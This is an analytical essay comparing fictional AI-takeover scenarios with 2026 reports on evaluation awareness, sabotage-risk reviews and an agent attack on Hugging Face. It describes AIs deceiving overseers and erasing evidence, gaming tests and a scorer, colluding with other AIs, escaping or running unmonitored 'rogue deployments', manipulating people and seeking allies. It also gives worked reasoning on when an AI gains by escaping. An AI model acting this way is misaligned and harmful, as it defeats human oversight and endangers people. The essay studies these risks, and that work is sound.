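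Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against people, and it is right. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own records. It is also more intelligent than Elara-3, and it points out whatever looks suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour. The human scientists can't settle the dispute, but they conclude that a model this capable, if misaligned, could probably protect its goals from further training. In that case, a company's only hope of getting an aligned model would be to shut down its best AI and train a new one by different methods.

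The White House decides that it can't keep running an AI that is more likely than not to be misaligned, and it orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy. By then China has had Agent-4's weights for weeks, through a theft that Agent-4 assisted. Chinese researchers study the published results with the help of Deep-1, their own leading AI, which is now Agent-4's partner. Deep-1 nudges them towards doubt, and most come to lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is, if anything, better aligned than Elara-3. DeepCent, the Chinese company, still freezes its copies as a precaution, but Agent-4 has already sent more copies to computers around the world.

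OpenBrain had the memo before the theft. If it had shut Agent-4 down at the end of September, there might have been no copies elsewhere. The leak, the executive order and the week of tests were each reasonable, but together they took about a month.

### Why people don't stop in time

Racing makes warnings harder to act on. In the AI Futures Project story, officials fear that shutting down Agent-4 will hand the lead to China, but they also see that neither country wins if a misaligned AI takes over. Officials who agree about the evidence could still vote differently, depending on how they weigh the two losses. Suppose that stopping would certainly lose the race and that continuing with a misaligned AI would certainly end in takeover. An official who thinks a takeover is twice as bad as losing to China should stop only if the chance of misalignment is above 50 per cent. One who thinks it is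 ten times as bad should stop if the chance is above 10 per cent.

Companies face a version of this choice now. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) describes an exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety. Calvin complained, among other things, that Anthropic had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a company can raise the whole industry's standards much more effectively from the frontier. That may be true, but any company near the frontier can say the same, and NeuroMorph's managers reason similarly when they deploy Neuro-3.

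The evidence is also hard to interpret, particularly when a model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model is misaligned, and an aligned model would pass the company's test 95 per cent of the time. If a misaligned model would pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 8 per cent. If a misaligned model recognises the test and passes 90 per cent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 29 per cent.

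This problem had already appeared by 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might weaken the company's alignment assessment. In the autumn, newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, the most aggressive model in tests by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagreed about whether training had improved the newer models or the models knew they were being tested. If a company wrongly credits training, it may trust a model that behaves well only when it is being tested.

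Even when a model's misconduct is plain, people can disagree about its motive. Calvin also complained about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that break-ins by its models were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Both explanations can be partly true, because a faulty setup can give a model an opportunity, and what the model does with it is still evidence about its training.

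People also depend on AI to find out what other AIs have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for break-ins by its models. AI agents first searched for relevant test records and identified about 141,000, but they missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, and found a break-in from January in it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no further cases of similar severity.

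No human team could realistically have done this, since reading 9.2 million records at ten minutes each would take one person more than 750 working years. But the result is only as trustworthy as the reviewer, which came from the same family as the models it was checking. If Claude models shared a blind spot, or had a reason to protect one another, a clean result would mean much less. Anthropic's account gives no sign that this happened, and the wider search did find the four known incidents again.

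In the AI Futures Project story, the president uses another company's model to judge the suspect AI, which makes the two less likely to share a flaw. Steven thinks an honest AI also has an advantage over a dishonest one, because a false account must have holes. But finding them takes time, and a government that fears losing a race may not wait.

### What Anthropic and its reviewers could rule out

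The closest real equivalent to the memo and the tests is the work companies now publish on whether their own models might turn against them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) described the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company was calling the risk from misalignment low. The two reports may not use the same scale, so the new wording is weak evidence that the risk changed.

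In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting everything a model does. It thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it is wrong about the last point.

METR's researchers reviewed this argument in October, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were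 not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, based on examples left out of the public version. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

METR's reasoning fits the stories closely. Agent-4 and U3 are dangerous because they are both misaligned and very capable, and in METR's view people were safe in July 2026 mostly because the models weren't capable enough. That protection weakens with each new model, and the loop that improves the models is speeding up. In November METR examined the part of the report about AI that automates research, this time with access to much more of Anthropic's private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found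 it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. If they had, outsiders could not confirm it until months later.

Anthropic lists several things it could have missed. Its models may be better at acting covertly than it believes, and they may recognize evaluations more often. Dangerous abilities or tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow, and some models may behave badly only in particular circumstances that are hard to find. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to other disclosures in Anthropic's document, including that in one case agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring, and that training had often exposed the models' written reasoning to grading. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write reassuring reasoning, which would make the text less useful for catching deception. In the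 slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people regain control partly by returning to a model whose reasoning they can read, so they would need that reasoning to be honest.

Amodei had discussed some of these worries months earlier in "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay published on 26 January 2026. He expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and thought that AI could get out of control. He considered the reply that companies test their models before releasing them, but still saw a need for other defences, including tools for looking inside models and laws that make companies disclose the problems they find. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay more worth reading for its remedies than for its warnings.

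Amodei thinks many of the people who worry most about takeover wrongly assume that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with total consistency. Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference, because a superintelligence with a hundred simple goals would use up the world as thoroughly as one with a single goal.

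The number of goals a model has could matter a good deal for detection, at least in the near term. A model with mixed motives should slip up more often than U3 does, which makes the stories where people find out more plausible. But it might behave well in nearly every test and badly in a few settings that nobody thought to try.

Published experiments can't yet settle how likely a hidden takeover is. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They assessed eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and the ability to self-replicate, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. That phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Deception had the broadest support, but researchers had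 mostly observed it in artificial settings, and some of it may have been the model imitating its training text.

Better experiments may not fully settle whether an AI would seize control if it could. To find out, researchers would have to give it a realistic chance, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues also warn that people may be unable to detect or recover from the most severe incidents after a model's release. Cotra adds that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the model learned in training to game them.

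## Getting out: theft, leaks and self-copying

Agent-4 stays inside OpenBrain in both endings of *AI 2027*, while in most of the other stories the AI gets out. An AI that expects its developer to shut it down has a reason to leave, but it would also lose a great deal by leaving.

### The price of leaving

Inside the company, an AI has computing power and permission to use it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 and trusts them to design their successor. The developer can no longer switch off or retrain a copy outside the company, but that copy has to rent or steal every chip it uses, and once people know about it, they will treat whatever it does as hostile.

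In AI 2027, Agent-4 considers copying itself out of OpenBrain in September 2027, while the company's researchers are gathering evidence against it. It treats escape as a last resort because it would then have little computing power, no alibi if OpenBrain caught it and no powerful allies.

An example with invented numbers shows why an AI might wait before copying itself outside. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of getting its way if it stays and nobody shuts it down, and a 10 per cent chance if only an outside copy survives. If it expects a 20 per cent chance of shutdown, its overall chance is 64 per cent without an outside copy (0.8 × 0.8) and 66 per cent with one (adding 0.2 × 0.1). If getting caught would reduce its chance to zero, the copy is worth making only when the risk of getting caught is below about 3 per cent. If the chance of shutdown rises to 90 per cent, its overall chance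 is 8 per cent without a copy and 17 per cent with one, and the copy is worth making when the risk of getting caught is below about 53 per cent.

A calculating AI would stay put while people trusted it and try to escape once they became suspicious, which is roughly what Agent-4 does. If that is right, a company's weights are most at risk just after its researchers begin to suspect one of its models.

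### Taking over without leaving

An AI might also get many of the benefits of escape without leaving its developer's computers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, where Clymer also worked, explained how in *Ryan Greenblatt on the 4 most likely ways for AI to take over*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2025. In what he calls a "rogue deployment", the AI uses the developer's computers for work that nobody assigned and nobody monitors.

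Greenblatt thinks this becomes plausible once a company has handed its research over to AI. The copies write so much code so quickly that the staff can't follow it all, and the staff may be wrong even about which programs have run. The AI could pursue its own projects and also tamper with the training of later models to make them loyal to it. Agent-4 does much the same when it designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4.

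Diverting a small share of the copies to secret work could be enough. If 1 per cent of OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 worked in secret, those 3,000 copies, thinking at about fifty times human speed, would have as much thinking time as 150,000 people. A copy running outside the company on rented chips could not easily match that.

Greenblatt also describes a mix of the two routes, in which the AI does its thinking on the company's chips but runs programs on servers elsewhere or works with a copy that has already escaped.

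An AI inside a company still has to decide how long to wait before acting. Greenblatt expects its chances of success to improve as people give AI more of the economy and the armed forces. But it might act sooner because it is impatient, or because newer models with different aims might replace it, or because people might get better at safety or react strongly to some scare. He sees an opportunity for people if safety methods improve faster than the models do, because an AI's chances then fall with time and it has to act early, while people can still catch it and learn from the attempt. If the models improve faster, the AI can wait, as it does for two and a half years in *AI 2027*.

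He is less hopeful about how people would react to catching one. He can imagine them saying that the company must have trained the model oddly, that their own company does things differently, or that an AI with a strange urge to escape couldn't do much anyway.

There is now some evidence about the inside route. METR worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to study what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them. Wiblin reported METR's conclusion that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments". Starting a minimal deployment, meaning a small unmonitored job, is much easier than steering a company's research for months. But Greenblatt was describing a company that AI already runs, and at least the beginnings of the problem have appeared well before that point.

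### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents went far outside their bounds in the summer of 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). Agents began breaking loose within OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. They became more active there in June and began hacking other companies in July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the AI manipulated people. OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

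The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra, both of METR, and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying it. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

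On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. An agent proves that it has broken into the target software by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but they noticed traces of one another in a system they shared, and one of them started a message board there. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". About 1,200 agents eventually used the board.

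Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, so they looked for a general way to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that had nearly used up their budgets, persuading them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks but would teach the group something.

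The agents attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, which might show how the scorer worked. Stealing answers seems to have mattered less, since many agents were already sure that their tasks had no solution. About 700 agents joined in, and on 11 July they became able to run their own code on the company's servers. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought the research would be useful to everyone on the board and because they tended to help their peers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents feared, so the flags they already had would have passed.

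The attack faded early on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once. The investigators could not explain why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day. On 16 July it disclosed that it had found and contained "an autonomous AI agent", with its own AI defences doing much of the detection, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Nearly six weeks later, the investigators put the number of attackers at about 700.

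The episode makes several parts of the stories easier to believe. OpenBrain's fear that Agent-4's copies might pass hidden messages looks reasonable, since the July agents communicated through a system that nobody had designed for messages. New agents that OpenAI started on 10 and 11 July found the board and joined in quickly, so the group's knowledge could outlast any one agent's run. The attack also resembled Greenblatt's mixed route, since the models ran on OpenAI's chips and acted on other people's machines, including cloud computing space.

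The attack is much weaker evidence for an AI with long-term plans like Agent-4's. The agents were working towards a passing score, and where they gave reasons for falsifying their records, the aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. They were reward hacking as a large organised group, so they resemble Neuro-2, the model behind the hospital deaths, more than a schemer. Wijk and colleagues do not trace the attack to any plan to copy the models' weights, and it collapsed when the runs ended.

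But the investigators could not say whether the same agents would have done worse in other circumstances, because that question was outside their agreement with OpenAI. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that often made mistakes. Their study stops at 13 July, and OpenAI has said that agents compromised more of its own systems after that.

Cotra, writing for herself in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot. The programmer Armin Ronacher was less alarmed about escape. In *P(doom)* (2026), he doubts that the world is anywhere close to an agent deciding to copy its weights onto other machines to survive, and he finds persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers) a more believable danger. He also worries that OpenAI and Anthropic operate at such a large scale that they can miss what their own systems are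 doing.

Ronacher still thinks self-copying is possible, and suspects the main obstacle is how carefully companies protect their intellectual property. Several of the stories begin with that protection failing.

### Theft and leaks

| Story | How the AI gets out | Do people notice? | Where it improves afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Agent-4 stays inside | There is no escape to notice | At OpenBrain |
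| Gwern Branwen | Clippy spreads to a billion hijacked devices | Not at first | On the hijacked devices |
| Mukobi | ALICE escapes from DeepMind | Yes, within days | The story doesn't cover this |
| Clymer | U3 gives itself to foreign spies and also reaches the open internet | No | Mainly at OpenEye |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | A company publishes a capable model; Agent-4 escapes more than a year later | Yes, both times | The early rogues hardly improve |
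| AI Futures Project story | Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers take its weights, and later publishes them | They miss the theft but see the publication | At DeepCent, for a few weeks |

Clymer's U3 avoids most of the disadvantages of leaving because the original stays at OpenEye, where the company keeps paying for its improvement. One copy goes to foreign spies, and others reach the internet from a poorly protected cloud server. The original works closely with these copies and supplies the intelligence, while they do things that OpenEye might notice if they happened inside the company. But U3 now has to stay hidden in several places at once, and the spies, for instance, have their own reasons to examine what they have stolen.

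Clippy has no company behind it, so it has to get its own money and computers. It raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme, breaks into a billion devices and trains a stronger version of itself across them. When governments try to shut down the internet, law-abiding companies go offline and the world falls into recession, but most of the separate networks keep running. This route assumes that an AI could efficiently train a superhuman successor on a vast number of scattered machines, which is a much bigger technical assumption than Clymer's.

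In the AI Futures Project story, Agent-4 wants an escape route that also gives it computing power, a cover story and an ally, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Chinese hackers had stolen OpenBrain's Agent-2 earlier in the year, so Agent-4 can expect them to try again. It does much of OpenBrain's security work, and it lets the next attempt succeed and hides the evidence. The hackers don't know they had help, and if OpenBrain discovered the theft, it would look like ordinary espionage. The stolen copy runs in a large Chinese datacentre, so Agent-4 doesn't have to rent chips. Deep-1, the AI that runs much of the datacentre, agrees to work with it.

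A host can change its mind, though. By the time DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4, the AI has sent others to a handful of cryptocurrency farms and small cloud companies. On 5 November it arranges for its weights to appear on every platform it can reach, including dozens of underground forums. American authorities get the big sites to take the weights down, but too late, and any government with enough chips can now run Agent-4.

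When Agent-4 publishes its own weights, it gives its enemies as many copies as they like to study and retrain. Steven assumes that Agent-4 has learned to protect its goals from further training and would refuse to work, or deliberately work badly, if someone used it against its own interests. If that protection were imperfect, the Americans could use the same weights to look for weaknesses, or train a version of Agent-4 to hunt the other copies.

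### When anyone can download the model

In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the first AI that could survive and copy itself without help appears inside a company in early 2026. About six months later, another company publishes the weights of a model that can do the same, so nobody has to steal them. The author also considers other ways a wave of self-copying AIs could start.

Real open models are following the best closed ones more closely than that. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

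These lags keep changing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Earlier open models were about two to six months behind at release. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

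A model's general score is a poor guide to any particular skill, and companies can remove some skills on purpose. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot measured how well its model could write working attacks on software and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. This makes a wave of rogue copies less likely to start from that model, but anyone with the weights and enough chips can train it further to try to restore the ability.

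One reader of the *Rogue Replication Timeline* thought that once the model was public, OpenBrain might ask its own stronger AI to test it, and would lobby for a ban on open models if the model turned out to be misaligned or if terrorists could adapt it. OpenBrain would have a motive, since a ban would also hurt its competitors. But a law takes time to pass, and it would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded. An American law also would not bind the Chinese companies that now lead in open models.

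A fast takeoff would make the open-weight lag matter much more. With a research speed-up of 50, three months would bring more than 12 years' worth of progress at the normal pace, so a three-month-old model would be far behind. Open weights are therefore a likely way for weaker AIs to get out before takeoff, but once takeoff is under way, copies of the most capable AIs would have to come from theft, a leak or the AI copying itself.

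In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, the US government uses Agent-2 for cyberattacks on China in early 2027 and lets it act on its own. Some copies rent computers, and a cloud company notices, copies the weights and sells access to them instead of telling the authorities. People also persuade a few copies to hand over their weights. Within a month, anyone with enough chips can run Agent-2, and it replaces most of the weaker rogue AIs.

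### A million rogue copies

The story has about 100,000 rogue copies by November 2026 and about a million by April 2027. That is 3.3 doublings in five months, or a little under 22 weeks, so the population doubles about every six and a half weeks. It must have grown faster at first. If it had started with 1,000 copies (an invented figure) at the beginning of July, it would have needed to double every three weeks to reach 100,000 by mid-November.

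| Purpose | Share in November 2026 | Copies | Why the share is this large or small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | People give them starting funds, and their earnings pay for more copies |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | States pay for them and can deny owning them |
| Miscellaneous | 7% | 7,000 | People release them with all sorts of instructions, some of them kind |
| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Governments and AI companies hunt these first |

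Most of these copies are more a nuisance than an enemy. Many of the money-makers break the law, but most pay their earnings to whoever released them. The destructive ones are about as good at hacking as human professionals, and most of their attacks fail. They do harm mainly by attacking targets that are poorly defended because human criminals tend to leave them alone, such as disaster relief. Their share never falls to zero, because other rogues keep turning destructive. By early 2027 the share engaged in cyberwarfare has grown to 25 per cent, which would be 250,000 copies out of a million.

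The rogue AIs can't improve themselves much. They can adjust their training slightly and build better tools around the model, but they don't have the chips for serious research. The public reaction in the story seems mild for a world with a million uncontrolled AIs and anti-AI protests of more than 50,000 people. In April 2027 OpenBrain's net approval is -32 per cent, compared with -28 per cent in *AI 2027*.

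Six supporting analyses accompany the story. Three forecast when AI will be able to replicate without help, what will start the wave, and how many rogues there will be. The other three cover regulation, control of Agent-4 and policy preparation. The forecast of rogue numbers includes a *saturation* level, at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult. In a comment, the author put the limit for copies of Agent-2 at a few million, because each one needs so much computing power. If the population kept doubling every six and a half weeks, it would pass three million in June 2027 and reach about 16 million by October, so growth has to slow soon after the population reaches a million.

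The size of today's open models illustrates this limit. Maier describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning it has roughly three trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). At one byte each, they would fill three terabytes of memory. If a chip has 200 gigabytes, each installation needs 15 chips, and a million installations would need 15 million. But one installation can serve many agents at once. If each ran 50, a million agents would need only 300,000 chips. A forecast of the ceiling can therefore be wrong by a factor of 50 because of how it counts copies. A large model's heavy memory use also makes a rogue copy conspicuous, which is how the cloud company in the story finds Agent-2.

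Governments in the story make it a crime to pay or help a rogue AI, though some countries welcome rogues as extra workers. They also require cloud companies to check their customers' identities, and the companies object because rogues are profitable customers. Agent-2 gets past most of these obstacles, often with help from people it has paid, deceived or threatened. The author thinks governments couldn't eliminate every rogue without shutting down most of the world's datacentres.

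Halting the growth would take much less. Doubling every six and a half weeks means net growth of about 11 per cent a week. Suppose the authorities already shut down 10 per cent of the copies each week, another invented figure. The survivors must be multiplying by about 24 per cent a week, so the authorities could hold the population steady by shutting down 19 per cent instead of 10. That is nearly twice the effort, but they wouldn't have to find every copy. It would probably get harder with time, because the careless copies would be caught first, leaving the ones that hide well.

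November 2026 has passed without any public sign of 100,000 self-sustaining AIs. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have been available for only a month, so it is too early to conclude much from how people have used them. Even in the story, the early rogue AIs matter much less than Agent-4, which escapes when OpenBrain plans to replace it with a safer model. Agent-4 is far more capable than any of the million copies already loose, but it still has few chips of its own when it first escapes.

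## Winning allies among people, states and other AIs

Most of the AIs that escape in these stories look for partners. An escaped AI can write, plan, break into computers and send money, but until it has robots, it needs people to own factories, sign leases, carry crates and stop the police from unplugging servers. If it wants a large datacentre that nobody will seize, it may also need a government.

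Partners also reduce the opposition. One reader of the AI Futures Project story linked it to Kokotajlo's older essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, who conquered far larger societies with small forces and many local allies. The reader expected an AI to team up with some humans in the same way instead of fighting everyone at once. Such allies can have good reasons for joining, as the Tlaxcalans who fought beside Cortés had for wanting the Aztecs gone, whatever they thought of the Spanish.

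### Recruiting people

Clymer's U3 picks people it can easily manipulate. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, a comparison of escape stories, describes how U3 finds criminal groups and cults and vaccinates them before it releases its pathogens. These groups help it set up industrial bases, so it can rebuild faster than the other survivors. U3 also tricks scientists into running tests for its bioweapons while they think they are working on a cure for Alzheimer's.

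The scientists are safer accomplices than the criminals and cultists because they do not know about the plot and so cannot reveal it. The criminals and cultists at least know that somebody has given them an unusual vaccine. To use invented figures, if U3 recruits 50 groups and each has a 2 per cent chance of alerting the authorities, the chance that they all keep quiet is only 36 per cent.

In Mukobi's *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, ALICE has no time to be so careful. It manipulates Google employees to escape, and within days it is swindling people out of millions of dollars and using oddly specific threats to make them deliver raw materials to unknown recipients. Others join cults that worship a "digital god" and carry out random-looking tasks for it. The scientist briefing the new institute's director guesses that ALICE might want to trade, because it still lacks computing power,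 wealth and perhaps the materials to build drones. Moments later, ALICE phones the president with demands.

The story ends before anyone hears the demands. Readers doubted that ALICE would trade fairly. One thought ALICE could copy itself to tens or hundreds of millions of devices, start wars and dominate the world within weeks or months, so any offer would be a pretence. Another thought it was stalling because people had discovered it too early. If ALICE really needs human suppliers, it has a reason to keep its promises to them, but only until it can supply itself.

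The rogue AIs in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* find more willing helpers. People hire them through the "Black Box", a freelance marketplace on the dark web, and many of the AIs form relationships that benefit both sides. By spring 2027 several hundred thousand rogue AIs and a few million human activists are campaigning for AI rights comparable to those of humans, and 20 per cent of people think AIs should have legal rights. Such rights could greatly help a misaligned AI, because if it could own property and rent computers in its own name, it would no longer need a human to do so on its behalf. But the campaign mostly antagonises the much angrier movement against AI.

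A reader thought the story underestimated how much effort rogue AIs would put into building human power bases, including cults. Its author had at first expected larger effects too, but noted that computing power limits the number of rogue AIs. That limit doesn't apply to their human followers. If each of a million AIs kept in touch with 100 people, they would have 100 million contacts.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives Agent-5 access to members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals, so it doesn't need cults. Agent-5 gives them excellent advice, trades favours and tells one official what another might support. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and they think the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 could perhaps attempt a coup in December 2027,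 but people could still shut it down, so it prefers to make itself indispensable.

This is the easiest of the recruitment plots to believe, because the officials only have to keep using a product that works, without keeping a secret or joining a conspiracy. However, it depends on OpenBrain first deciding to trust Agent-5, and an AI that people know has escaped can't count on that trust.

### Agent-4's offer to governments

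In the AI Futures Project story, by November 2027 the Americans have shut Agent-4 down and the Chinese have frozen it. It could still try to kill or disempower everyone, or it could bargain for a share of future resources. Either would be easier with the support of governments, which have datacentres, weapons and leaders who can be persuaded. Deep-1, which has improved so much that DeepCent has renamed it Deep-2, already has great influence in the Chinese government, and Agent-4 wants similar influence in other governments.

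After publishing its weights, Agent-4 contacts the leaders of several dozen countries and tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust Washington even less, because the Americans will have superintelligence within a year and will then be able to turn every other country into a client state. Agent-4 offers technology and weapons to keep up for the time being, a way to press the Americans to stop, and help with problems at home. It says the host government can watch everything it does and switch it off at any time. It mentions personal gain to leaders who might be tempted. The pitch ends with installation instructions.

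The pitch is persuasive because much of it is true. The United States is racing towards superintelligence, and countries without a comparable AI would be at its mercy. But the assurance that the host would stay in control is false. Even a government that would rather nobody hosted Agent-4 might accept if it expected its rivals to do so.

Washington answers with threats and a rival offer:

| | Hosting Agent-4 | Accepting the American offer |
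|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | An AI it can run on its own chips | A share of 15 per cent of America's AI chips, with a version of Elara-3 it can adapt |
| Who can cut off access | The host, or so Agent-4 promises | The United States |
| What it costs | Expelled diplomats and trade restrictions | American inspectors in its large datacentres, looking for signs of Agent-4 |
| The main danger | Agent-4 has aims of its own | Dependence on Washington, with no promise of future models |

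The American offer is large. *AI 2027* gives China about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the United States had 70 per cent (an invented figure), its fund would hold 10.5 per cent, nearly as much as China has. If the fund were divided equally among 50 countries, each would get about 0.2 per cent.

The closest American allies, including Japan, Germany, France and Israel, also get votes on a few of the most important AI decisions and quickly accept. Some other countries take the chips. More than a dozen countries, among them Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse inspections and cautiously start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks.

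Agent-4 then creates demand for its own services. It helps hackers, terrorists and crime syndicates, and some governments give it a role in policing and cyberdefence, where it quickly reduces crime. If anyone connects it to the criminals, it claims the criminals tricked it into helping. It and Deep-2 also run tens of thousands of fake online accounts that stir up anti-American feeling. As war looks more likely, frightened governments let Agent-4 control the targeting of drones and missiles.

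The hosts get less than Agent-4 promised. They use Agent-4 for cyberattacks on American AI projects, but Steven, who wrote the story, estimated in a longer draft that such attacks would slow American progress by only about 10 per cent. If superintelligence was a year away, the attacks would delay it by little more than a month. A reader thought attackers could achieve much more by also targeting power supplies and employees.

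Kokotajlo finds this much upheaval in a few months a bit too fast, and the treaty that follows a bit too optimistic. He still takes the sequence seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises. Those exercises are some evidence about how people reason in a crisis, but a player can commit a country to a decision in minutes, while a real leader has to persuade ministries, generals and perhaps a parliament. It seems plausible that a frightened government would try Agent-4 in November, but less plausible that many would trust it with missiles before the end of the month.

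### Why Agent-4 and Deep-1 join forces

Agent-4 made its most important alliance in October, when Chinese hackers brought a copy of it to DeepCent. The company asked Deep-1 to learn what it could from the copy. Deep-1, which was also misaligned, started a few copies of Agent-4 and got around the company's monitoring to talk to them.

Deep-1 could have tried to use Agent-4 without making a deal, and Steven considered two ways it might have done so when a reader asked. Deep-1 could have studied Agent-4's weights directly, but they were hard to interpret, and importing Agent-4's abilities might have brought in some of its goals. Or it could have put Agent-4 to work as a researcher, but Agent-4 would have understood what was happening and deliberately done poor work. Agent-4 insisted on full cooperation or none, and it could threaten to leave because it had some hope of escaping elsewhere.

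Deep-1 accepted the alliance because its prospects were poor. The Americans had far more chips, so one of their models would almost certainly overtake it. Suppose Deep-1 thought it had a 1 per cent chance of getting everything it wanted alone, and that the two AIs had a 10 per cent chance together. Even if it thought Agent-4 would betray it half the time, and expected two thirds of the winnings otherwise, the alliance would be worth 3.3 per cent of everything (0.1 × 0.5 × 2/3). An AI with a better chance of succeeding alone would have been more cautious.

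Agent-4 and Deep-1 then carried out what Steven compares to a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs worked together throughout DeepCent's research, and Agent-4's ideas made Deep-1 much more capable. They stayed allied because neither could seize power alone, though each would have liked to do so once cooperation stopped being useful.

A reader asked why Agent-4, which was smarter than Deep-1, didn't take over the merged operation. Steven answered that people at DeepCent still decided which models ran on their servers, and they trusted Deep-1 more than an American model. If Agent-4 misbehaved, Deep-1 could probably persuade them to shut it down. Steven conceded that a gradual merger would have been more rational. He had made it abrupt partly to save space, and he wasn't sure he had the game theory right.

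His explanation is less convincing after DeepCent freezes Agent-4 in late October. By then Deep-2 is nearly as capable as Agent-4 and still has its place in the datacentre, so it might have abandoned the alliance. Agent-4 becomes valuable again once governments start hosting it, but for a week or two before that, Deep-2 has little reason to stay allied except the expectation that they will.

### A bargain that outlasts mutual need

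By late November the two AIs put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10 per cent. The American model, Elara-3, is improving faster than they are, so waiting would lower their chance further. In December, after an Iranian attack on an American-owned datacentre fails to set off a wider war, they offer to let Elara-3 have Earth if they can have most of space.

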